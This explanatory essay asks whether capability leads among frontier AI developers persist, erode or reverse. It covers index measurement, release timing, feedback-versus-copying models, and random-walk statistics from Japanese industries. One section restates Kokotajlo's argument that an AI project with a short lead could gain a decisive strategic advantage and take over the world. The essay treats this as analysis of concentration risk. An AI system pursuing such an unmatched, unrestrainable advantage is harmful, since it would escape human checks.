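# Whether leads between frontier AI developers persist, erode or reverse

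## What it means for an AI developer to be ahead

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In late 2026, three companies clearly qualify: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. Several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are some months behind.

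Whether a lead among frontier AI developers lasts matters well beyond the companies, because if small leads tend to grow, one firm could end up with abilities that nobody else can match or check. If leads tend to close instead, several firms will reach any given ability at about the same time. Finding out which is happening first requires a definition of a lead and a way to measure it, and the usual measures can disagree by months.

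### How developers build and test a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Moonshot's Kimi-K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text over an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the parameters a little after each error. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer then tests the model for safety and releases it.

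All of this takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. A developer has to divide its compute between training the next model, running smaller experiments to work out how to train it, and serving the current one to customers.

Developers and outside testers measure a model's capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they get nearly everything right. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher on either.

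### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty D, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is then

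1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores on record at once. Easy benchmarks tie the older models to the scale and hard ones separate the newer models, so two models need not have taken the same tests. Suppose one model scores 50% on some benchmark and a rival has an index score five points higher. With a slope of 0.2 (an invented value) the rival should score about 73%. With a slope of 0.05 it should score about 56%, and the benchmark would barely tell them apart.

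The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long the task takes a skilled human.

In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the best score had sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer.

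Scores are less precise than the league tables suggest. In the same earlier analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then the top model, scored 154.0 with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is almost seven points wide, or close to six months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 with a range from 149.0 to 157.0, so the two ranges mostly overlap. Because one calculation produces every score, some of the error is probably common to both models, and the difference between them may be known more precisely than either score. Even so, a two-point lead on this index is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

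Scores also change after they are published, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On 23 October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed the same two models at 169 and 166, so the gap had grown from two points to three.

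A single score also doesn't show differences between fields. OpenAI was ahead overall but behind in software engineering, the skill that matters most directly for building the next model. Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 164 on software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1, and 170 on mathematics, a record at the time.

Benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. Developers can train towards particular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, while much real work is not easy to grade. The ECI is still the best single measure for comparing developers over several years, and most of the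 comparisons that follow rely on it. It works better for trends over a year than for the order of the top three in a given week.

### Three measures of a lead

The simplest measure is the level gap, the difference between two developers' best scores on the same date. In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart put both Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5) and OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) at 169 and Google (Gemini 4 Argon) at 166, a level gap of three points.

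Points mean little to most people, so analysts convert a lead into time by dividing the gap in points by the frontier's average pace. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a three-point lead is about two and a half months. The result depends on the pace chosen, and at half that pace the same lead would be about five months. A lead can therefore stay the same in points but shrink in months because all developers are improving faster.

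The matching delay is the time between one developer reaching a score and a rival reaching it. Nobody can know the delay until the rival matches the score, so any earlier figure is a forecast.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), draws nearly the same distinction. Its backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and its forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two differed when scaling01 estimated them in July 2026. Kimi-K3 had a preliminary score of about 155.5, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, had an estimated 161. This level gap of 5.5 points was equivalent to a little under five months. But the fitted trend for Chinese models reached 161 only in March 2027, a matching delay of 11 months, with a plausible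 range of roughly nine to 14. The matching delay was longer because three months had already passed when Kimi-K3 appeared, and because the Chinese trend was slower than the US one and so needed more time to cover the same distance.

On a given measure, a lead persists if the gap stays the same or widens, erodes if the gap shrinks, and reverses if the follower overtakes the leader. "Gap" here means the level gap unless otherwise stated.

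### Four months or eight days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported that the model scored a record 174 on the ECI, up from the previous high of 169. At 14 points a year, that five-point increase equals a little over four months of progress, which could easily have been read that week as a four-month lead for Anthropic.

On 17 November, OpenAI published the system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI reported the same day that the model roughly tied with Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the top two models on the index. OpenAI took eight days to match Fable 5.2.

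OpenAI must already have been building the model, since it could not have done four months of research in eight days. On 2 November, a week before Anthropic's release, the Chinese technology site ifanr reported in the headline of *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had surfaced. A leak in a headline is weak evidence by itself, and this one also named a "Fable 5.5", whereas Anthropic went on to release 5.2. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also suggests an earlier start, because it includes a section on the model's use inside the company and evaluations of biological, chemical and cybersecurity risk and of the model's ability to improve AI systems, and that kind of work starts well before a release date.

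Release dates alone can make one of two equally advanced developers look well ahead. Suppose two companies' internal models are always level and improve by 14 points a year. Each company releases a model every four months, the second always eight days after the first. When the first company releases, its rival's newest public model is nearly four months old and scores 4.4 points lower. Eight days later, the second company releases a model that scores 0.3 points higher than the first company's. Anyone comparing public models during those eight days would see a lead of almost four months, even though the companies were level internally.

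The real case is similar. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 169 before 9 November and roughly tied again after 17 November, so Anthropic's lead eroded almost completely without reversing. Some of the five points may also have been noise, because the uncertainty ranges are wide.

The eight-day matching delay shows how long Anthropic had the top public model to itself. It does not show how quickly OpenAI can copy an Anthropic advance, because a copying delay would start when OpenAI first learned what Anthropic had done, and here both companies had worked in parallel for months. Estimating how far ahead a company's research is requires many releases, or smooth trend lines fitted through them. scaling01 prefers the trend lines but concedes that they hide sudden changes of pace. One model can also change a trend line considerably. Anthropic's trend was 25 points a year with Mythos Preview in the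 data and 18 without it.

Whether GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable are tied depends on the test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on the ECI but trailed it by three points on the index of Artificial Analysis, another independent tester. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. Being at the top of the index also does not guarantee competence at a job. When Hong tried both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

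### Leads the public cannot see

Every figure so far concerns models that outsiders could test, but a developer's own staff usually get a model earlier. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, although scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the version Anthropic launched. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. One model can therefore have several dates (the end of training, first use by staff, access for partners, public release), and counting from a different one could lengthen a matching delay of eight days or reverse the order of the two developers.

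Some models are never released to the public without restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Safeguards can also distort benchmark scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the earlier Fable 5 was tested, about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index went to an older, weaker model, and that no one could independently evaluate the unrestricted Mythos 5.

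A developer's unreleased model may matter most to whether its lead compounds, because its engineers can use that model to build the next one. Anthropic writes that during prerelease testing its new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would not otherwise have been feasible. A rival with equal public scores might be ahead or behind in the models its staff use, and public data cannot show which.

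### Capability, revenue and compute

People also call a company ahead when it earns more or owns more chips, and either can be true of a company without the best model. Kan and colleagues observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, so a company that sells an adequate model cheaply can win a good deal of business. For this reason, OpenAI sells two models, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A company could therefore keep its customers even if it lost the top place on the ECI for months.

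If two developers have equally capable models but one has enough compute to run ten times as many copies, that developer has an advantage because it can serve more customers or put more AI agents to work on research. scaling01 argues that index scores understate the American lead over China for this reason. The three kinds of lead can also reinforce one another, since revenue buys compute, compute helps to train better models, and better models attract revenue. How strongly they do so is a separate question from which developer has the highest score today.

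## The argument that small advantages compound

A lead in AI can grow because the company with the best model can use it to write code and run experiments, finish the next model sooner, and then use that better model to build the one after it. Its rivals do the same with weaker models. If the effect is strong enough, a lead of a few months could turn into one that nobody can close.

Early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept swapping places every few months. Patel argued that if coding models make their developers so much more productive, the company with the best one should keep its lead. Amodei replied that the advantage was growing like a snowball but had until recently been too small to determine who was ahead, so several companies were at roughly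 the same point. He guessed that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

Amodei has said something similar about countries. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes an essay in which he sees at least a possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help to make smarter ones. In neither place does he say that small leads must grow. That stronger conclusion needs four premises:

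1. Developers differ in their rate of progress.
2. The differences last, so the same developer stays faster for years.
3. Being ahead speeds a developer up further.
4. Copying does not cancel the advantage.

If the leader is consistently faster than its rival, its lead grows at a steady rate, like the distance between two runners who each keep a constant pace. The lead grows faster as it gets larger only if being ahead speeds up the leader more than copying speeds up the follower. Everyone agrees that AI companies learn from one another, but they disagree about how much.

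There is good evidence that AI speeds up the companies that make it. The strongest evidence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) comes from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic's overall rate of progress on well-scoped tasks was double that of a year earlier, and that the company's own use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. At OpenAI, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before the model's general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that it let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months. His post is weaker evidence about research, because he was promoting a product and the plans were for launches at a developer conference.

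None of this shows that AI speeds up the leader more than the follower. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the same acceleration starting across the industry. If every frontier developer gets an equal boost, none gains on the others. Some of a leader's advantage also goes directly to its rivals. Amodei told Patel that other companies with their own coding models use Anthropic's internally, and that Anthropic does not prevent this perfectly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) states that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field".

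Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, also treats the lead as insecure. It warns that if one laboratory paused alone, the main effect would be to change which laboratory leads.

### Two developers on the same path

Suppose two developers are identical except that one started six months later. The follower always reaches each level six months after the leader, but how the difference in their levels changes over time depends on whether growth is speeding up, steady or slowing down.

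The philosopher Toby Ord sets out a standard way to describe that shape in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought is a research organisation). With A for the level reached and k for a constant, the speed of growth is

dA/dt = kA^p

The exponent p sets how strongly the current level affects the speed of growth. At p = 0 the level has no effect, and growth is linear, a fixed amount each year. At p = 1 the speed is proportional to the level, and growth is exponential, a fixed percentage each year. Between the two, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Above p = 1 growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the equation the level becomes infinite on a definite date, though any real process would reach some limit before then.

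If growth is linear, a developer six months behind the leader stays behind by the same absolute amount, and the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's falls towards one as both rise.

If two developers improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays fixed while the absolute gap grows. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a developer six months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival can. If the leader can handle 16-hour tasks today, the follower can handle tasks of just under six hours. A year later, the leader can handle 128-hour tasks and the follower 45-hour tasks. The gap has grown from about ten hours to more than 80, although the follower is still six months behind.

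Hyperbolic growth makes the ratio explode. For p = 2, the level is A = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. The leader's level divided by the follower's is then

1 + (delay)/(T − t)

With a six-month delay, the leader is 1.1 times as capable as the follower five years before T, 1.5 times one year before and seven times one month before. The ratio grows even though the follower makes no mistakes and stays six months behind. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same reasoning to national economies, where an initial lead under this kind of growth keeps growing.

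On the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points are roughly one doubling of task length, so exponential growth in task length appears as a straight line, and a constant ratio between two developers' task lengths appears as a constant gap in points. At 14 points a year, a six-month delay is always a seven-point gap. If the gap widens while the delay stays at six months, both developers are speeding up.

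### A developer that is always slightly faster

Now suppose that one developer consistently improves 10% faster than its rival, gaining 15.4 points a year instead of 14. If they start level, the faster developer is 1.4 points ahead after one year, a gap that would take the slower one 1.2 months to cover. The lead grows by the same amount each year, reaching seven points, or six months, after five years.

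A 10% advantage in speed therefore makes the lead on the index grow steadily, but the lead doesn't compound. The gap looks larger when measured in task length, because every five points on the index doubles the length of task a developer's models can handle. After five years, the faster developer could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as its rival's, but only if it had stayed faster the whole time.

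An advantage of this size would also be very hard to detect. Even the seven-point lead after five years is about as wide as the uncertainty range of a single score, and one unusual model can shift a developer's fitted trend by several times the yearly difference in this example. Even if some developers are lastingly faster than others, it could take years to confirm this from public scores.

### A simple model of the gap

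To see when a lead compounds, we need to put the rate advantage, the feedback from being ahead and the catch-up from being behind into one equation. The model here is an illustration, and its numbers are chosen for convenience. Let G be the gap in points between two developers, and let

dG/dt = a + (f − c)G

The left side is how fast the gap changes, in points a year. The rate advantage, a, stays the same whatever the size of the gap. Feedback, f, is the extra speed the leader gets for each point it is ahead, and catch-up, c, is the extra speed the follower gets for each point it is behind. If c = 1, for instance, a developer trailing by three points gains three more points a year than it would with no one to copy.

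If c is larger than f, the gap settles at a/(c − f), where the follower's catch-up exactly offsets the leader's rate advantage and feedback. If f is larger than c, the gap keeps growing, and grows faster as it widens. If they are equal, feedback and catch-up cancel, and the rate advantage alone widens the gap by a points per year.

Take a = 1.4, as in the last example, and c = 1, and let the two developers start level. The gap in points is then:

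| Feedback f | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | settles at 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | settles at 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 12.0 | 44.7 | grows without limit |

With f = 0.5, being ahead speeds up the leader, but the lead still levels off at 2.8 points, or less than two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. For a lead to compound, the feedback has to be stronger than the catch-up, so it isn't enough to show that leaders benefit from leading.

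The first-year gaps in the table range from 0.9 to 1.5 points, far too close together to distinguish with the index. The runaway case is obvious by the fifth year, but the leader is already 12 points ahead.

Feedback that is too weak to make a lead compound can still make it last longer. Suppose a company jumps five points ahead through one unusually good model. Half of the excess over the long-run gap disappears in about eight months with f = 0, and in almost 17 months with f = 0.5. Someone who watches for a year could easily mistake a slowly eroding lead for a permanent one.

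In the runaway case, the faster developer doesn't always win. With f = 1.2, if the slower developer gets more than seven points ahead by luck, the net feedback in its favour outweighs its rival's 1.4 points a year, and its lead keeps growing. Strong enough feedback makes the premises about lasting differences in speed almost unnecessary, because even two equally good developers would separate as soon as either got slightly ahead.

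Amodei's guesses to Patel allow a crude estimate of f's real value. If the speed-up from AI rose from 5% to between 15 and 20% in six months, a developer whose models were six months behind would have progressed some 10 to 15% more slowly than Anthropic for that reason. At a pace of 14 points a year, a developer seven points behind would have fallen a further 1.4 to 2.1 points behind each year, so f was about 0.2 to 0.3. METR's finding implies a higher value by late 2026. If Anthropic's pace doubled in a year, and AI accounted for between half and all of the increase, the same arithmetic gives an f of very roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

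Both estimates are probably too high. They assume that the follower uses only its own older models, whereas rivals can buy access to the leader's, and that faster research turns one for one into points on the index. Even if the estimates were correct, leads would compound only if c were lower still, and c = 1 in the table is an assumption. However, the equation treats f as constant, and f seems to have risen during 2026, which favours the argument.

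### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made an early and unusually explicit case that a lead could last, though he later found a mistake in it. He was responding to people who expected AI progress to be gradual and spread over many projects, and who concluded that no single project could get far ahead. He accepted their premise, using the researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance at 30% or more that one AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough that the project could take over the world if it chose to.

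Kokotajlo started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete too. He inferred that, in the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have defeated the rest of the world combined. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

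He then used a toy model to explain how a project could keep such a lead. In the model, projects discover innovations and decide whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoard plus everything that anyone has published. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, so it makes discoveries slightly faster and adds to its hoard faster than the others do. It can pull away even if it makes fewer discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because it can also use what the others publish.

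Secrets leak, but Kokotajlo thought that leaks would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he reasoned that one company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can. Critics replied that a company that keeps all its technology to itself has nothing to sell, and will fall behind rivals that grow rich through trade. A company can avoid this by selling the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Frontier developers do something similar when they sell access to a model but keep its parameters private.

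Some months after publishing, Kokotajlo concluded that the step about keeping a lead was wrong. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. Suppose the field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has. The others need three years to catch up. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the others can catch up in less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 such ideas to stay three years ahead.

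He explained the error with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. At 10 metres a second they are 30 metres apart, and at 30 metres a second they are 90 metres apart. The distance triples, but the second car is still three seconds behind. This is the best case for the leader, in which neither project shares anything. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. Both cars go much faster while the distance between them grows only a little, so the time between them becomes much shorter.

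Kokotajlo therefore judged that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the 20th century. He still believed that short leads could be decisive when progress is fast, and that a single company with 30% of the relevant research at the start would probably have enough. In his revised view, much depends on what share of the leader's progress comes from work that only the leader can use.

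The correction also changes how to read the gap model. Feedback can depend on a developer's level, as when a more capable model speeds up research. The follower then gets the same boost once it reaches that level, so the two developers are like the cars. With no rate advantage and no copying, the gap in points grows but the delay stays the same. Any copying shrinks the delay, even if f exceeds c.

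For example, suppose a = 0, f = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and the leader starts seven points ahead and improving at 14 points a year, which gives it a six-month lead. After three years, the gap has widened to almost 13 points, but the leader is now improving at about 34 points a year, so its lead in time has shrunk to four and a half months.

Feedback can also depend on rank. Kokotajlo lists several things that might lengthen a lead, including the talent and investment that go to the project known to be first, the data that come with more users, and lobbying for rules that hold competitors back. A follower that reaches last year's frontier does not get these advantages, because another developer is still ahead. Such feedback can increase the time by which followers trail the leader, so evidence that money and researchers concentrate at the leader would support the compounding argument more than evidence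 that AI speeds up research in general.

Months may be the wrong measure of a lead, since power over a rival may depend on how many more ideas a company has rather than how long the rival needs to find them. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. A company seven times as capable as its nearest rival might do a great deal in six months. But if the worry is that nobody will ever be able to match or restrain the leader, a shrinking time lag is reassuring, provided the leader does nothing irreversible before others catch up.

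### Evidence for and against each premise

The growth and profits of ordinary companies are evidence about whether differences in performance last from one year to the next. The trends of individual AI developers are more direct evidence, but they cover only a few years. Experience, profits or data could be expected to help the leaders in chips, disk drives and web search stay ahead, so the histories of those industries test whether such feedback was stronger than rivals' ability to copy.

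In AI, the time followers take to match a frontier model is evidence about copying, although companies working in parallel can match each other without copying. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are evidence about feedback, but only a comparison between the leader and a follower could show that the feedback favours the leader. How often the lead changes hands tests all four premises at once, but it is weak evidence unless we know how often the lead would change by luck. Even a long record of changes would come mostly from years when, by Amodei's estimate, AI's contribution to its own development was too small to notice.

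## How long a lead would last by chance

Kato and Honjo (2009), in *The persistence of market leadership*, found that market leaders in Japanese manufacturing kept their positions for about 20 years on average, counting from 1975. Some leaders would last for years through luck alone, and we need to know how many before we can treat that average as evidence that being ahead helps a company stay ahead. Frequent changes of leader need the same check, because two nearly level developers will often swap places by chance.

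The business historian Alfred Chandler held that leading companies tend to stay ahead because they have superior capabilities, which change slowly. The opposing view, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that rivals soon overtake leaders. Either side could cite an average lead of 20 years as support, because neither had said how long a lead would last if no company had any advantage.

The economist John Sutton supplied that missing benchmark. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, asks what happens after the gap between a leader and its nearest rival narrows. On Chandler's view, the gap should tend to widen again to the level that matches the two companies' capabilities, while on Schumpeter's it should tend to keep narrowing. In Sutton's neutral case, the gap follows a random walk, moving by a random amount each period, as likely up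 as down, regardless of its earlier moves. Lien (2006), in *How Long Is Long, and How Short Is Short?*, points out that this benchmark is neither long nor short because it assumes no tendency for a narrowing to continue or reverse.

In the previous section's equation for the gap, the neutral case has no rate advantage (a = 0), feedback equal to catch-up (f = c), and added random shocks. Chandler's view corresponds to a positive rate advantage with catch-up stronger than feedback, so the gap keeps returning to the same positive level.

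### Why luck produces long leads

The mathematician William Feller showed that chance alone keeps one side ahead for much longer than most people expect. Futility Closet's *The Paradox of Goals* (2015) repeats his example of Peter and Paul, who toss a coin 20,000 times, one scoring on heads and the other on tails. Peter is 88 times more likely to lead throughout than the two are to lead for exactly 10,000 tosses each. The most likely number of lead changes is zero, however long the game.

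The effect appears even in short games. In 20 tosses, heads leads throughout with probability 0.176, and so does tails, according to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Probability of Long Leads*. One side is therefore ahead for the whole game about 35% of the time, while each side leads for exactly half the game only about 6% of the time.

As a fair coin is tossed more times, the proportion of heads gets closer to a half, but the number of heads minus the number of tails has no tendency to return to zero. After 20,000 tosses the typical difference is about 141. If one player scores a point for each head and the other for each tail, a player who is 141 points ahead is as likely to win the next toss as to lose it, and will probably stay ahead for a long time. *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Denrell, 2004) applies this to business and shows that lasting differences in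 profit are likely even among firms that start out identical, if their resources grow and shrink at random.

Companies are rarely identical. Sutton borrows a comparison with basketball from the economist Barry Nalebuff. After two teams draw level, the gap between their scores follows a pure random walk if they are equally good, but drifts in the better team's favour if they are not. The scores may still draw level again when one team is better, but this becomes less likely as the game goes on. Unusually few changes of lead can therefore be a sign that one side is better, provided we know how many to expect between equals.

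### A formula for the survival of a lead

Suppose a leader is ahead by g points, and the gap typically moves by s points per period (strictly, s is the standard deviation of its movements). The probability that the rival has not overtaken after t periods is

erf(g / (s√(2t)))

where erf, the error function, is a standard curve that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the number inside the brackets grows. The formula comes from a symmetry argument. Once the gap reaches zero, it is equally likely to end up on either side, so every path that touches zero and finishes with the old leader ahead has a mirror image that finishes with the rival ahead. The chance that the leader loses its lead at some point is therefore twice the chance that it is behind at the end.

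For example, suppose that the gap between two AI developers moves by 3 points a quarter on the ECI, a figure chosen only for illustration. Random movements partly cancel, so over four quarters the typical movement is 6 points and not 12. A leader that starts 2 points ahead then has a 37% chance of being behind at the end of the year. Doubling that gives a 74% chance of losing the lead at some point, so the lead survives with a probability of about 26%. A 5-point lead survives the year with a probability of about 60%. Over longer periods, the chances are:

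| Starting lead | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 26% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| 5 points | 60% | 44% | 29% | 21% |
| 10 points | 90% | 76% | 54% | 40% |

When only luck changes the gap, a 5-point lead has a 40% chance of disappearing in its first year, but if it lasts five years, it has a better than 70% chance of lasting another five. The odds improve because the leads that survive are mostly those that luck has widened, and wider leads are harder to lose. Someone who looked only at long-standing leaders could easily conclude, wrongly, that being ahead helps a developer stay ahead.

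The result depends heavily on s. If the gap moved by only 1 point a quarter, a 5-point lead would survive five years with a probability of 74% instead of 29%. The result also depends on how often we compare the developers. The formula counts a lead as lost even if the rival gets ahead for only a week and then falls back. If we compared the developers only at the end of each quarter, we would miss such episodes, and the 2-point and 5-point leads would appear to survive the year about 46% and 72% of the time.

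Luck on this scale can also hide a real advantage, so changes of lead don't rule out a lasting difference in speed. A developer that is consistently 10% faster gains 1.4 points a year on its rival, as in the earlier example. If the two start level and the gap moves randomly by 3 points a quarter, the faster developer is still behind after five years about 30% of the time.

*Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (Clauset, Kogan and Redner, 2015) tested the formula on 11,744 National Basketball Association games. According to the formula, a 10-point lead is 90% safe with just under eight minutes left, as is an 18-point lead at half-time. Across all leads, the formula overstated the leader's chances by at most 6.2%. In American college football, small leads were much safer than predicted, possibly because the teams there are more unequal.

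Clauset and colleagues estimate that differences in team strength matter about as much as random scoring in a typical professional basketball game, yet a formula that ignores strength still fits the data well. An industry could likewise match the random walk even if its leader were better than its rivals.

### Sutton's 45 Japanese industries

Sutton applied the benchmark to 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries, including beer, margarine, photocopiers and motorcycles, using about 23 years of annual market shares starting in the mid-1970s. He chose Japan partly because mergers are rare there, so a change of leader nearly always means that one company outsold another.

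A random walk requires movements of a stable size, but large companies' market shares move by more percentage points than those of small companies. Sutton found that the typical movement grows roughly with the square root of the share. The share of a company with 40% of the market moves by about twice as many percentage points as that of a company with 10%, but by only half as much relative to its size. One reason might be that a bigger company has more products, whose gains and losses partly cancel out. Sutton therefore took the square root of every share before measuring the gap, which made the movements comparable within an industry.

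Hickey (2023) later reproduced the square-root pattern in *Simple model of market share dynamics based on clients’ firm-switching decisions*, using a model in which companies have no strategy. Customers reconsider their supplier at random times and are more likely to choose one that already has many customers. For a wide range of settings, a few large companies share the market and keep the same ranking for long periods. If the chance of being chosen is exactly proportional to size, and companies without customers cannot attract any, one company eventually gets the whole market, although it was never better than the others.

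Sutton's first test doesn't require an estimate of each industry's volatility. He took the years after the top two companies' market shares first crossed and split them into two equal periods. If the gap between the shares follows a random walk, the chance of another crossing in the second period is exactly 50%. Volatility doesn't affect this chance, because a more volatile gap tends to grow wider in the first period but can also close by proportionally more in the second. The first crossing came early enough for the test in 18 industries, so the expected number with another crossing in the second period was nine. Sutton found five. A result of five or fewer would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time, which is suggestive, but 18 industries is a small sample.

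For the main test, Sutton simulated the random walk in each of the 45 industries, drawing from the movements that had occurred there, and added up the chances that the second-placed company would overtake the first. In the 2004 version, the second-placed company had overtaken the first in 11 industries after 15 years, compared with a predicted 14.7. The 95% range ran from 9.4 to 18.9, so luck could easily explain the shortfall. When he repeated the test from other starting years, the results fell outside the range in two of four cases.

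The published version makes a stronger case for persistence. *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007) reports a bias towards long leadership in "at least some industries", and the authorised Spanish translation, *Dinámica de participación en el mercado y el debate* (2007), gives the full results. Over 23 years, the original leader lost its place to a rival in 18 of the 45 industries. The random walk predicted 25.2, with a 95% range starting at 19.2, so leaders lasted longer than would normally happen by chance. The firm that started in second place overtook the leader in 14 industries, which was also below the prediction for that narrower count but within its 95% range.

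Twenty-seven leaders stayed on top for the whole period, and chance alone would have kept about 20 of them there. Luck and a head start are therefore enough to explain most of this persistence, but the extra seven or so seem to need another explanation.

### What kept the other leaders in place

Later changes of leader were rarer than the random walk predicted only in the 35 industries where the leader had not changed during the first five years. In the other ten, they matched the prediction. Sutton looked for a feature of the industries that would explain the difference but found none, and his case histories suggest why.

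New products came quickly in both the cash register and margarine industries. In cash registers, one company after another gained a technical advantage, and market shares swung widely. In margarine, rivals copied every successful product almost at once, so shares hardly moved. Fast copying helped preserve the ranking because the leader could copy too.

Even within one industry the pattern could change. Japanese brewers spent the late 1970s competing over novel bottles and cans, with little effect on their market shares. In the 1980s Asahi, then fourth, introduced Asahi Dry beer. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place. Sutton doubts anyone could have predicted the different outcomes from measurable facts about the industry, because they depended on what each brewer believed about its rivals' chances of success.

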